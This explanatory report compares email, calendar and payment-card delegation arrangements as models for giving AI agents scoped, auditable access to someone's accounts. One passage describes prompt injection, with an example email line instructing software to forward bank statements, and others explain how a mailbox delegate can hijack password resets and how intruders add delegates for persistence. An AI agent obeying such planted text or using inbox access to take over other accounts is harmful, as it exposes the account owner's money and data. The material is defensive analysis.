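# Human account delegation as a model for AI agent access

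## What does it mean to delegate an account?

Account delegation lets one person act in another person's account with permission that the service recognizes. The account owner grants the access, and the delegate uses it under their own identity. Email providers, card issuers, banks and government agencies offer versions of it, designed mostly for assistants, relatives and caregivers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as sending mail or paying a bill. Delegation arrangements differ in how they work, which affects whether they would suit AI agents.

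An 81-year-old man has begun to miss things, including an electricity bill and an appointment at the heart clinic. His daughter lives four hours' drive away, so she asks his neighbour to help. The father is glad of the help and writes down his bank and email passwords for the neighbour, who logs in to the bank's website with his username and password and pays the electricity company $94. Because the login details are correct, the bank records that the father paid. A month later, a payment of $1,800 to a roofing firm appears on the account. The father does not remember making it, and the neighbour denies making it. When the daughter phones the bank, it can tell her only that someone used her father's login.

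Suppose instead that the bank lets the father name the neighbour as his delegate. She signs in with her own username and password, and the bank checks each payment against what the father has allowed. For example, he might let her pay only companies he already pays, up to $300 at a time. The bank rejects the roofing payment because it falls outside those limits. It pays the electricity bill and records her as the person who acted and him as the owner of the account.

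Then the neighbour moves away, and the daughter sets up an AI agent to take over, with her father's consent, which raises the same choice again. If the agent logs in with the father's password, the bank's systems cannot distinguish it from him and it has all his permissions, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a legal update on the restrictions that large US banks announced that October. The same month, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported, citing an investigation by the news site Axios, that customers do give agents their passwords.

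However, a bank can often guess from signs other than the password that software is using an account. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot transactions in which an agent is using a customer's credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. But the bank can't tell from that guess what the father asked the software to do.

### Impersonation and delegation

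By using the passwords on the card, the neighbour impersonates the father. Impersonation here means acting in an account with the owner's own credentials, so that the service cannot tell the owner and the helper apart. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since the father agreed to it. According to the same banking source, an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorized if the account holder chose to share the login. The owner's consent is separate from the service's recognition of the helper, and the neighbour has only the consent.

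*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a technical standard for swapping one digital credential for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A receives all the rights that B has within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity and explicitly acts as B's representative, and a single credential can name both.

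Impersonation on this definition can be limited. A credential might work for only an hour, or only once, and still present its holder as B. Limiting what a helper may do is therefore separate from identifying the helper. A bank could also identify the neighbour without limiting her, by giving her a login of her own that lets her withdraw all the money in the account.

Knowing who is acting can help prevent mistakes as well as assign blame afterwards. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical case from medicine. A physician uses an AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which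 the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the user as an AI agent, it could have flagged the video for a human to review.

### What is different about an AI agent

Plenty of software already acts in people's accounts. A standing order, for example, follows a fixed rule to pay the rent on the first of the month. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, reserves the word "agent" for AI systems that take actions based on decisions made while the model is running. An agent told to "keep on top of Dad's bills" has to work out from his mail which bills exist, which are genuine and which he would want paid.

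That makes the limits of the grant harder to determine. As South points out, a click on a "pay" button is a clear expression of intent that a service can record. A forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top, however, leaves the agent to infer how much authority it has. The limits of a grant are called its scope, which is the set of actions, data, amounts and dates it covers. The neighbour's scope at the bank was payments to existing payees up to $300.

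A limit is more dependable when the service enforces it than when it appears only in the agent's instructions. The daughter could type "never pay more than $300" into those instructions, but the bank would have no record of the limit and would carry out a larger payment if the agent ordered one. South and colleagues make this point with the example of buying a flight. If a user pastes card details into the agent's context and tells it to keep to a budget, the budget depends on the agent behaving reliably. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

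One reason for their caution is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A message in the father's inbox might look like a notice from the water company but contain a line telling any software that reads it to forward his last three bank statements to some address. People fall for fraudulent letters too, but an agent that can read all of his mail and also send mail can both receive such an instruction and carry it out. Prompt injection can also override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, but not one that the service enforces.

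### Authority in law

Law and software use some of the same words for delegation, which can be confusing. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to let another person, the agent, act for them and under their control, and the agent accepts the role. Kleinberger (2011) states in his textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. A lawyer would call the father the principal, but this report calls him the account owner.

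A human helper can commit the owner to something through either actual or apparent authority. Suppose the father tells his pharmacist, "My neighbour collects things for me, put them on my account," but privately tells the neighbour that he means prescriptions only. She comes home with a $160 blood pressure monitor. Actual authority is the power the owner gave the helper, including what she reasonably believes he wants based on what he has conveyed to her, so the neighbour had no actual authority to buy the monitor. She did have apparent authority, which is the power an outsider may reasonably believe she has because of what the owner said or did. Both rest on a reasonable belief that traces back to the owner, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), but actual authority depends on the helper's belief and apparent authority on the outsider's. The father therefore owes the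 pharmacist $160, and the neighbour has broken her duty to stay within her actual authority. If he had never spoken to the pharmacist, the neighbour's own assurances would not have been enough, because apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court.

The pharmacist knew she was dealing with a neighbour and could consider whether the father had authorised the neighbour to act for him. A bank that receives the father's password assumes it is dealing with the father, so nobody asks whether a helper had authority until something has gone wrong.

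### Three arrangements that people confuse

People use "giving someone access" to mean three different things. The first is sharing a password, as the father did with his card. The service treats whoever has the password as the owner. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "connect this app" buttons, lists the problems with sharing credentials with outside applications. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets overly broad access, which the owner cannot limit to part of the account or to a period of time. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything it protects. The owner also cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all the others. Most of these problems also arise when a neighbour is given a card.

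An account owner can authorize an app without showing it a password. Suppose the father wants an app to gather his bills into one list. The app sends him to a sign-in page that the bank trusts, where he enters his password and approves the access the app requests. The bank's authorization server then issues the app an access token, a digital credential that lets software act within a stated scope without the owner's password. Each time the app requests data, it presents the token, and the bank checks that the token is valid and covers the request. The father can withdraw this token without affecting his other apps. Hardt gives the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site.

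A token shows the bank that a certain piece of software is calling, with the father's approval and for stated purposes, but not who is using the software. If the daughter opens the bills app on her own phone with her father's app login, the bank receives the same token as before. Even the software's identity can be poorly established. South describes a registration method, common among tools for AI agents, that lets any program sign itself up and obtain credentials with no link to a real developer or company. He also finds that services often log an agent's requests the same way as the user's own actions, so a service may receive information about the software but not keep it.

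Of the three, only naming a delegate is designed to identify another person. The neighbour logs in with her own credentials, and the bank checks that she has been granted access and records her name beside the father's. But if she gives her login to her son or to an AI agent of her own, the bank still records her name, and whoever uses the login is impersonating her instead of the father.

An AI agent can hold any of these positions. Some agents operate a web browser as a person would, in a session the owner has opened or with a password the owner has supplied. South regards their actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's. Others hold an access token like any other app. South and colleagues want agents to have the delegate's position, an arrangement they call authenticated delegation. The service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts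 for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific actions it takes. The bank already checks the last two for a human delegate. The first check is new, and a bank needs it if it wants to treat software more strictly than human delegates.

### Five questions for comparing arrangements

We can use five questions to compare four outwardly different kinds of delegate with each other and with what an AI agent would need: email delegates, extra cardholders, caregivers who handle someone's banking, and people who represent a taxpayer before a tax office.

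1. **Who may be a delegate?** A service may accept anyone the owner names, or only people whose identity it has checked, and it may or may not accept software. It also has to decide whether a delegate can bring in someone else. The American Law Institute's rule for people is that an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

2. **What may the delegate do?** This is the question of scope, and of who enforces it. For the father's bank account the narrowest useful grant is read-only access, which would let a helper see that a bill is overdue without being able to pay it.

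3. **What does the service record?** An audit log is the service's record of who did what in an account and when. Banks face this question with the agents they run themselves: a source quoted in the Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* listed the systems an agent accessed, the actions it took and whether a person approved them. The father's daughter, trying to trace $1,800, would have been content with the second item and a name.

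4. **How does access end?** A grant may run out on a set date. Revocation is ending it sooner. In law a revocation takes effect once the helper has notice of it, and even then apparent authority can survive until outsiders have reason to know better; the pharmacist goes on filling the bag until someone tells her to stop. A service that holds the grant itself can simply refuse the next request. The owner's death or loss of capacity can also end a helper's authority, although a written document can provide for it to continue through incapacity, which is often the very situation a family is planning for.

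5. **Who bears a loss?** The $1,800 could fall on the father, the neighbour or the bank, and with an AI agent the company that supplied it is a further candidate. The blood pressure monitor shows that the person who overstepped and the person who has to pay the outsider can be different people. For AI agents in bank accounts the evidence is thin: Gulf News found no confirmed case of a customer losing money in the activity that Reuters and Axios described in October 2026.

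## What can an email or calendar delegate do?

The father's card lists his email password as well as his bank password. If he uses Gmail, he can take the card back and add the neighbour as a delegate. She can then read, send and delete his messages from her own account. Google and Microsoft both offer this kind of access, which is typically used by assistants who manage an executive's inbox and calendar. Their systems differ a good deal in how precisely an owner can limit what a delegate can do, and in how much anyone can find out afterwards about what the delegate did.

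### How a Gmail delegate gets access

Gmail checks the owner's identity before he can add a delegate. According to Google's help page *Delegate & collaborate on email*, he has to add her in a browser on a computer because the phone app doesn't have the option. He enters the neighbour's address, and Gmail sends her an invitation with a confirmation link. The invitation expires after a week. After she accepts, it can take up to 24 hours before she can use the account. She then signs in to her own Gmail and picks his inbox from the account menu, which opens it in a new tab.

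She never learns his password, so her position differs from that of someone holding the card. But Gmail mostly checks him, and she only has to show that she can open mail at the address he typed. Some AI agents now have their own mailboxes, and these steps don't establish whether a person or a program will be reading the mail.

In a workplace, an administrator decides whether employees can delegate their mailboxes, and can also add a delegate to an employee's account. Google's developer page *Manage delegates* describes how an organization's software can add delegates in bulk. Gmail marks these delegates as accepted immediately, without sending a verification email. Delegates on a work account must belong to the same organization, so an executive can't use Gmail delegation to give her husband access to her work email.

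A personal account can have up to 10 delegates, and a work or school account can have up to 1,000. The developer page still lists an outdated limit of 25 for work accounts. Google's *New limit when granting access to your Gmail account* (2011) announced the increase from 10 to 25 in November 2011, and its *Expanding the Gmail delegate limit* (2021) reported the increase to 1,000 in January 2021. Google's *Work with delegated Gmail accounts from mobile devices* (2026) still gave the limit as 1,000 in June 2026. The developer page may still list 25 because Google kept that limit in 2021 for delegates who manage a user's contacts.

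Google says that, with typical use, 40 people can work in a delegated Gmail account at once. Heavy users and automated processes, such as browser extensions that check the mailbox often, can lower that number. Gmail therefore allows some software in delegated mailboxes, but treats it as extra load and does not give it a separate kind of permission.

### How Gmail access ends

The owner removes a delegate by clicking "Delete" beside her address in his settings. Google's instructions for adding a delegate don't include a step for setting an end date, so if the neighbour is only helping until the daughter visits at Easter, the owner has to remember to remove the neighbour afterwards.

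Google warns that a delegate can still get into an account whose password has expired, and advises the owner to reset the password or remove the delegate. The delegate signs in with her own password, so the expiry of the owner's need not affect her. If a company lets a departed manager's password lapse and assumes that this has closed the mailbox, the manager's former assistant could still read the mail. But if an administrator requires the owner to change his password at the next sign-in, his delegates get an error message until he does.

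Administrators can turn off delegation for a whole organization, but according to Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, this only suspends existing grants. If an administrator turns delegation back on a year later, every old grant immediately becomes active again. An assistant who has since moved to another department regains access to her former boss's inbox unless someone has individually removed her as a delegate.

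### What the Gmail grant covers

Gmail delegation is all or nothing within the mailbox. A delegate can read, send and delete mail and, according to the developer page, view and add contacts. The father has no setting to let the neighbour read his mail but not send any, or see messages from the electricity company but not from his solicitor.

As a delegate, the neighbour can delete ten years of the father's email, but she faces stricter limits outside the mailbox. She can't change his password or open his Google Account settings. She also can't chat or hold video meetings as him, save attachments to his Drive, insert pictures from his Google Photos or add to his task list. Google says that delegates have permission only to manage email, and that it withholds features connected to other services or to sensitive settings. It also withholds automatic writing suggestions, spelling checks and Gemini,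 its AI assistant.

Until the summer of 2026, delegates could work only in a web browser. Google then extended access to its phone apps for personal and work accounts, with the same limits on the number of delegates. Owners don't have to do anything to allow this, so access they granted with an office computer in mind now also works on a delegate's phone.

### Exchange separates reading from sending

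Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organizations, and most people use it through Outlook. It has three separate permissions for the access that Gmail combines in one. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* describes them as follows.

| Permission | Can the delegate read the mailbox? | Can the delegate send from it? | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
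| Full Access | Yes, and can add and remove items | No | Nothing, as the delegate can't send |
| Send As | No | Yes | The owner's name only |
| Send on Behalf | No | Yes | "[Delegate] on behalf of [owner]" |

An assistant who handles all of an executive's mail therefore needs Full Access and one of the sending permissions. A payroll clerk might need only permission to send notices on behalf of the personnel department's mailbox. Replies, which could contain bank details or medical notes, would go to that mailbox, which the clerk can't open. If an administrator grants both sending permissions, even by accident, Exchange uses Send As, and the delegate's name doesn't appear on messages she sends from the mailbox.

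Unlike read-only access, Full Access lets a delegate delete items as well as read them. Exchange can also grant access to individual folders instead of the whole mailbox.

Send As is delegation within Exchange but looks like impersonation to recipients. They can't tell a delegate's message from one the owner wrote, although Exchange can identify the delegate because she signed in under her own name. Gmail allows something similar on work accounts. A delegate's address appears on messages she sends from a personal account, but on a work account an administrator can show both addresses or only the owner's, or let users choose.

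Hiding the delegate is often harmless. For example, when six people answer mail for a help desk, customers do not care which of them replied. It matters more when the recipient of a message, such as a payment approval, would act differently if they knew an assistant had written it.

### The secretary in the email standard

The phrase "on behalf of" reflects a distinction email has made since the 1970s. A message has a From field for its author and can have a separate Sender field for whoever sent it. IETF's *Standard for the Format of Text Messages* (1977) required the Sender field whenever the sender was not the author.

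IETF's *Standard for ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982), which replaced it, illustrates the rule with the example of George Jones and his secretary. The secretary, who has a separate login, sends a message for him. George's name goes in the From field and the secretary's in the Sender field, and replies go to George. In another example, George wants the secretary to handle replies too, so the message also has a Reply-To field with the secretary's address.

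Both documents also required the Sender field to identify a specific person or program, so the name of a shared login was not enough. When software generated a message, they recommended that the field name the human responsible for the program, "since computer programs cannot be held accountable for their behavior". That recommendation applied to mail-sending programs on a research network, but the recipient of an email from an AI agent would want similar information.

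Later versions of the standard are less strict. The 2008 version, RFC 5322, still uses the example of a secretary. Leiba (2013), in *Update to Internet Message Format to Allow Group Syntax*, reprinted its passage on the two fields with small changes, and the passage no longer includes the advice to name a responsible human. If one person writes a message and another sends it, both fields "should" appear, but the Sender field is compulsory only when a message has several authors, as when an assistant writes to a client for two partners. A Send As message that leaves out the delegate would have broken the 1982 rule, but now it only departs from a recommendation.

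Neither field proves anything by itself. Leiba points out that most mail programs present the From address as the origin of a message and that a sender can make up that address. When the delegate is honest, "on behalf of" shows the recipient that a delegate sent the message, but it does not show what the owner allowed the delegate to say.

### Calendars allow finer limits

An owner can share a calendar much more selectively than a mailbox. Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* sets out five levels of access:

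1. See only when the owner is free or busy.
2. See the details of events.
3. Edit events, with private ones appearing only as free or busy time.
4. Edit events and see their details.
5. Edit events and decide who else may use the calendar.

The third level suits the father well. He marks Thursday's appointment with a cancer specialist as private, so the neighbour sees only a busy block from two to four. She can book the plumber for another time without learning where he is going, but she can't move or edit the appointment. If he marks a private event as "free", she doesn't see it at all.

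Google's earlier system had four levels of access. Brown University's *Share a Google Calendar*, a guide for its staff and students, explains that only people who could edit a calendar could see its private events. Anyone who wanted help with scheduling therefore had to let the helper see everything. The newer level lets a helper change a calendar without seeing everything in it.

The separation can fail when the owner's settings conflict, because Google applies the broader one. Restricting the neighbour's access does little good if the father has made the details of the whole calendar public.

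The fifth level lets a delegate give other people access to the calendar. The neighbour could add her son, and the father would have authorized that in advance, perhaps without thinking about it. Gmail is stricter, because the owner has to confirm his identity to add a mail delegate.

Outlook's calendar permissions follow a similar order. The owner can let a colleague see only when the owner is busy, see the titles and locations of events as well, see all event details, or edit the calendar. A separate delegate role lets someone handle meeting invitations for the owner, who chooses whether the delegate can see items marked private.

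In March 2026 Google began sending a delegate's meeting updates in the name of the calendar's owner, according to Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Recap March 9th*, a reseller's summary of Google's announcements. Guests get a tidier message, but if a delegate moves a meeting to the wrong day, guests will think the owner did it.

### What the service records

Exchange keeps an audit log for each mailbox, on by default in every organization. Microsoft labels each entry as an action by the owner, a delegate or an administrator. An administrator who has Full Access to someone's mailbox counts as a delegate. Software that has Exchange's special permission to impersonate users counts as an administrator, so the label depends more on the method of access than on the kind of user.

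By default, Exchange records a delegate's access to mail, deletions, messages sent under either sending permission, and changes to folder permissions or to the rules that sort incoming mail. The default log also includes calendar entries a delegate creates, but not those the owner creates.

If an assistant moves a hospital letter from an executive's inbox to the deleted items folder, an administrator can search the log and find the action under the assistant's name. The executive can't open the log records directly, even though Exchange stores them in a hidden part of the executive's mailbox.

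The log has several gaps:

- **Time.** Exchange deletes records after 90 days by default. An administrator can lengthen that period, but Microsoft warns that doing so doesn't make events older than 90 days searchable in the audit log. A family or company that discovers a problem after four months may be too late.
- **Detail.** Exchange doesn't log the opening of folders by default. If an administrator switches this on, Exchange merges a delegate's visits and makes one record per folder in 24 hours. An assistant who opened the "Salaries" folder once and one who opened it fifty times that day would leave the same folder record.
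- **Exempted users.** An administrator can exempt a named user from mailbox logging. Exchange then records nothing that user does, whether in their own mailbox or as a delegate in anyone else's.
- **Location.** Some multinational companies keep mailboxes in several regions. If a delegate in one region works in a shared mailbox in another, the mailbox's log leaves out those actions.

The exemption is the most serious of these because it applies to a person, not a mailbox. An executive could reasonably believe that Exchange was logging everything in her mailbox when it was not logging the one delegate who used it daily. The default settings are otherwise quite good. They record most of what an owner would ask about after a dispute, and the organization has to take a deliberate step to lose that record.

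A personal Gmail user can see much less. The father can see his delegates in his settings, and the neighbour's address appears on messages she sends for him. Gmail also shows him recent sessions in his account, with times and approximate locations. None of this shows what each delegate read or deleted. If the hospital letter had vanished from his inbox, he might find it in the bin, but Gmail would not show whether he or the neighbour had put it there.

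That difference probably matters little between friends. But private individuals, including older people who rely on a helper, have the least detailed record and no administrator to ask.

### Why access to mail reaches other accounts

The main weakness of mail delegation is that other services use email to check identity. Shops, energy companies and pension providers commonly let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Many services also email a one-time code to confirm that the right person is signing in. Both methods assume that only the account owner can read the inbox, which is no longer true once the owner has a delegate.

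The neighbour could pose as the father on the electricity company's website and request a password reset. The reset link arrives in his inbox, which she is entitled to read. She chooses a new password and deletes the message. Gmail identifies her as a delegate under her own name, but she has passed the electricity company's checks as the father, so it records everything she does as his.

Google stops a delegate from changing the password to the Google Account itself, which is the most valuable one to protect, but it doesn't hide messages from other companies. A calendar owner can mark an event private, but Gmail's mail delegation has no similar setting to hide a bank's security messages from the delegate. In Exchange, a delegate with Full Access can read a password-reset link when it arrives, but one with only Send As or Send on Behalf can't.

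A delegate who can read, send and delete mail could also get into any account that can be recovered with the inbox alone, and the owner may not remember which accounts those are. An AI agent with the same access could do the same, with the added risk of prompt injection.

How much this matters depends on the other service. If the bank sends its codes to the father's phone or requires a fingerprint on his own device, reading his email won't be enough to get in. He can also have reset links sent to a second address that he doesn't share. But he has to make these changes account by account, and since he already misses his electricity bill, he will probably need help, perhaps from the neighbour herself.

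A delegate can do much of this just by reading, so removing the power to send would not prevent it. If a helper only needs to know about unpaid bills, sending copies of the bills would be safer than giving access to the whole inbox. The father could set up a rule that forwards messages from the electricity company to the neighbour. She would not see his other emails, though the rule might still forward a reset link from that company.

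After breaking into a mailbox, some attackers have added another account they control as a delegate, or given it permission to open particular folders. This lets them keep reading the mail without signing in as the victim again. The access looks like an ordinary office arrangement, and a victim who sees no strange sign-ins may not think to check the list of delegates.

Google tells users who find a delegate they didn't add to change their password immediately, and tells those with a work account to ask whether their administrator added the delegate. Gmail's identity check makes it harder for an intruder to add a delegate, and on a work account the intruder also needs a second account inside the organization. In Exchange, the permission stays on the mailbox until somebody removes it. Exchange logs all changes to folder permissions by default, so an administrator who checks the log within 90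 days has a good chance of finding out when an intruder granted access to a folder and from whose account.

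## How is spending by an authorized card user limited?

The father can also give the neighbour a payment card of her own. The card's issuer can limit her more precisely than Gmail does, because it checks most purchases before approving them and can refuse one that is too large or from the wrong kind of shop. But most extra credit cards have few such limits, and let the second person spend up to the owner's whole credit limit. Some British banks offer a debit card for helpers, which can draw on only a small sum.

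### Adding and removing a user

A cardholder can add another person to a credit card account as an authorized user, who may then spend on it. The cardholder still has to repay what the authorized user spends, according to Chase's *Understanding your credit limit and the impact of adding an authorized user*.

Issuers usually ask the owner to identify the new user. According to American Express' *Share Benefits of Membership*, the owner has to supply the user's legal name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or an equivalent tax number. The user must be at least 13, and an account can have up to 10 authorized users. Capital One asks for a name, email address, phone number and date of birth, according to its *Understanding personal credit card user roles*. An AI agent has no date of birth, so an owner couldn't honestly complete either form for an agent.

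Some issuers also require authorized users to have a particular relationship to the owner. In the UK, Barclaycard's *Add a cardholder* limits additional cardholders to close family members over 18 who live at the owner's address. This rule would exclude both the neighbour and the daughter.

A Capital One owner can remove a user online or in the app, but can't add that user back later. If the neighbour is only going away for a month, the father should lock her card instead. According to Chase's *Setting a spending limit for authorized users*, a Chase owner can usually lock a user's card online but has to phone or send a secure message to remove the user.

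A joint account holder has a much stronger position than an authorized user. On the card described in Fidelity's *Adding trusted family and friends to your credit card account*, a joint owner has the same access as the primary owner and shares responsibility for existing and new debts. Capital One doesn't let one joint cardholder remove the other.

### What three US issuers offer

| | American Express | Capital One | Chase |
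|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit for each user | From $200 per billing period | Available, but the page gives no amounts | Not on most personal cards |
| Separate card number | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed reports since 2025 |
| How the owner follows spending | User's name under each transaction | Instant notifications of who bought what | Alerts for large purchases, but generally no list by user |
| What the user can see | Her own spending, online | Her own activity, online | Statements and notifications go to the owner |

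The details about names come from American Express' *Beginner's Guide to Adding an Additional Card Member*, and the details about statements come from Chase's *Terms and Conditions*. The evidence on Chase's card numbers is weak because it comes from two members of the travel forum FlyerTalk, Nick92 and jdsva (2025), who discussed a report that Chase had started giving each user a separate number.

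Few consumer cards offer spending limits for individual authorized users. NerdWallet contacted several major issuers for *Which Credit Cards Let You Set a Spending Limit for Authorized Users?* and found that only American Express offered them on all its consumer cards. WTOP's *Credit cards that let you set spending limits for authorized users* (2026) also found that only a few issuers offered such limits, and that some of the limits were partial. Bilt, a US card company, gives account owners more control than most issuers do. They can set monthly and per-transaction limits for each user and choose the types of merchant where that user's card works.

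The American Express limit is an aggregate cap, which restricts the total a delegate may spend over a period. A limit on each transaction is much weaker on its own. The father's rule at the bank was $300 at a time, which would have allowed six payments of $300 to companies he already pays. Those payments would have totaled $1,800, the same as the roofing bill.

### Separating managing from spending

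The father may need more help with the card bill than with shopping. Capital One lets him appoint one account manager, who can see every transaction, set up automatic payments and add authorized users. But the account manager can also do everything an authorized user can, including make purchases and take cash advances. On business accounts, the owner can choose whether to give a new user a card, according to Capital One's *Manage Spend Limits*.

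American Express separates the two roles more clearly. Its *Around the block, or around the world, have someone in your corner* describes two levels of access for an account manager, who has her own login. With limited access, she can view the balance, pay the bill, download statements and dispute charges. With full access, she can also add employee cards and manage their limits. The limited role would suit the daughter, who could notice an overdue bill from four hours away and pay it without being able to shop on the account. The full role carries a risk like that of letting a calendar delegate share the calendar, since a manager who can't spend on the account herself could order a card that lets someone else do so.

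Barclays makes a similar distinction between additional cardholders and account supervisors on its UK current accounts. An additional cardholder gets a debit card, and the owner can limit each transaction and cash withdrawal or block certain merchants, according to Barclays' *Authorised users*. An account supervisor oversees the account instead. Under Barclays' *Authorised User Additional Terms*, the father could let his daughter, as account supervisor, see all his transactions and set controls on his debit card, which would protect him from his own mistakes as well as the neighbour's.

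### Cards made for helpers

A disabled person who needs someone else to buy groceries often has to lend them a debit card. Toby Mildon, who has a muscle condition that affects his mobility, described this problem to Starling Bank, the mainly app-based British bank where he is a customer. He now gives his support workers a second card, called the Connected Card. Starling introduced it in April 2020 for customers isolating during the pandemic (Starling Bank, 2020).

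The customer creates a separate pot of money in the app and transfers up to £200 into it. According to Starling Bank's *Give someone a card to spend on your behalf*, the helper can spend only from that pot and can't see the main account. Other banks use different limits:

| Card | Money it can reach | Blocked uses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank Connected Card | Separate pot of up to £200 | Online shopping, cash machines, gambling | Anyone the owner gives it to |
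| Lloyds Bank's *Customer access tool*: Trusted Person Card | Main account, up to £100 of purchases and £100 of cash a week | Online, phone and foreign purchases | Anyone the owner gives it to |
| Santander's *Carer's Card Key Facts Document* (2026): Carer's Card | Separate account of up to £1,500 | Gambling and lottery tickets | Up to two registered carers |

*Delegated spending cards* (Taylor, 2025) listed cards from Starling, Santander and Lloyds as available. Starling was still offering its card in July 2026, Santander issued new terms for its card in April 2026, and Lloyds still invites applications. The banks behind a fourth product, the Companion Card, no longer offer it. RBS (2020) announced that customers of NatWest, Royal Bank of Scotland and Ulster Bank could load it with up to £100 every five days.

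Starling Bank tightly limits spending by someone who borrows a Connected Card, but it doesn't identify the borrower. Under the *Starling Connected Card Terms and Conditions* (2025), the bank calls this person a "delegated user" but doesn't ask for their name, and it issues the card in the account owner's name. If a father lent his card to two helpers in the same week, he would see a supermarket purchase in his app, but the bank couldn't tell him which helper had made it.

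Santander identifies each carer, who has a card, a PIN and an online login, and receives statements for the separate account. But the access is broader, because a carer can send bank transfers and could move the whole £1,500 to another account. Santander's April 2026 terms limit cash withdrawals from this account to £300 a day, although MoneyHelper's *Carer's Card accounts*, a guide from a UK public service, lists no limit.

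The two banks also end access differently. Starling lets the owner lock the card in the app or empty the pot, but cancelling the card requires asking the bank. Santander lets either the owner or the carer end the arrangement by phone or in a branch. It also removes the carer if it learns that either of them has lost mental capacity, or that the owner has died.

An AI agent could not currently use Starling's card, which works only in a shop's card machine and has no virtual version. An agent could use the same kind of pot if the bank allowed online payments from it.

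### Business cards and virtual cards

Employers had finer controls before most families did. Chase lets the owner of an Ink business card set a limit for each employee, although most of its personal customers can't do the same. Capital One's business tracker shows how much an employee has spent in a billing cycle, including pending purchases. *Managing spending limits for specific cards for your business*, from the payment company Wise, describes daily and monthly limits on each card, in addition to separate limits for the cardholder and the account. The lowest limit applies, so raising the limit on one card may not let the employee spend more.

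A company can also restrict a card by merchant category. Card networks give each merchant a code for its type of business, such as petrol station or restaurant, and the issuer declines purchases under codes the company has blocked. This control is imprecise because the issuer normally sees the shop and the total but not the items bought, so someone with a card restricted to supermarkets could still buy wine or gift cards.

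A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card. Some issuers can tie one to a single merchant. The father could have a number that worked only at his electricity company, up to $150 a month. A thief who copied it couldn't use it at a furniture shop, and an AI agent could pay the bill without access to his other money. The electricity company could still charge the wrong amount within the limit.

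Companies can also separate managing virtual cards from using them. In *Assign roles*, a help page for one company card service, a bookkeeper can view transactions but can't change anything, while a card manager can create cards and budgets. Administrators can manage every account but can see card numbers only for virtual cards issued directly to them.

MoneyHelper suggests supermarket gift cards as a simpler option for families. A volunteer can spend a card only at the named shop and up to the amount loaded. Taylor found that Sainsbury's and Asda still sold gift cards designed for volunteers.

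### When the limits take effect

When the neighbour pays, the shop normally asks the card issuer to authorize the purchase. The issuer can decline it if the card is locked, the merchant is blocked or the amount would exceed a limit. If the daily limit is $500, for example, the issuer typically declines purchases above that amount until the next day, according to PayPal's *What are spending and credit limits?*.

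Alerts and statements arrive after a purchase, so they can help the owner notice a problem and lock the card before the next purchase, but they don't prevent the first one. If a Chase customer and an authorized user privately agree to a limit of $200 a month, Chase doesn't enforce it and will approve a $900 television purchase as long as the account has enough credit.

Even a limit that applies at authorization has gaps, which American Express describes in unusual detail:

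- **Missing or partial authorization.** A shop may not ask for approval, or may ask for less than the final charge. A restaurant gets approval for the meal before the customer adds a tip. Hotels, car rentals and petrol stations can cause the same problem.
- **Repeated charges.** Purchases billed on a recurring basis may fall outside the limit, so a forgotten subscription could take the total above $200.
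- **A limit set midway.** Earlier purchases in the same billing period don't count. If the neighbour spends $180 before the father sets a $200 limit, she can spend $380 in that period.
- **Refunds.** Returned goods don't restore the allowance. If she spends $200 and returns a $150 coat, she still can't buy anything else until the next period.

American Express requires the owner to pay even when a charge exceeds the limit. Its Australian terms also exclude from the limit some purchases that merchants submit late, such as those made on a plane, if the owner set the limit after the purchase but before the merchant submitted it.

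The spending limits on the British helper cards have similar gaps. Starling usually rejects a payment that would take the pot below zero, but an offline payment may still go through. Lloyds warns that spending can sometimes exceed its weekly limits, and Santander's *Carers Card Account* warns that the bank can't stop some payments.

### How much could the father lose?

Suppose the father goes into hospital for four weeks and doesn't check his accounts. The first row below assumes that he has all of a $3,000 credit limit available, which is the limit Chase uses as an example. The figures also assume that no spending exceeds a limit, that he adds no money and pays no card bill during those weeks, and that Lloyds' weekly limits reset on the day he goes in.

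| Arrangement | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Second card on a $3,000 credit line | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The same line with a $200 limit on purchases per billing period | $200 | $400 |
| Lloyds' weekly limits | £200 | £800 |
| Starling's pot holding £200 | £200 | £200 |

The total in the second row rises to $400 if a new billing period starts while the father is away. Lloyds and Starling both allow £200 at first, but Lloyds' allowance renews automatically every week, while only the father can refill Starling's once it runs out.

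He can also lose more than $3,000 over time. If his bank pays the bill automatically, the credit becomes available again, and the neighbour could spend another $3,000 the next month. While the credit line is used up, the issuer may also decline his own card.

A pot limits the loss only until he tops it up. If he refilled it to £200 every week without checking what the neighbour had bought, he could lose £10,400 in a year. But he can check before each refill, and someone who steals the card can take no more than the money already in the pot, apart from any offline payments.

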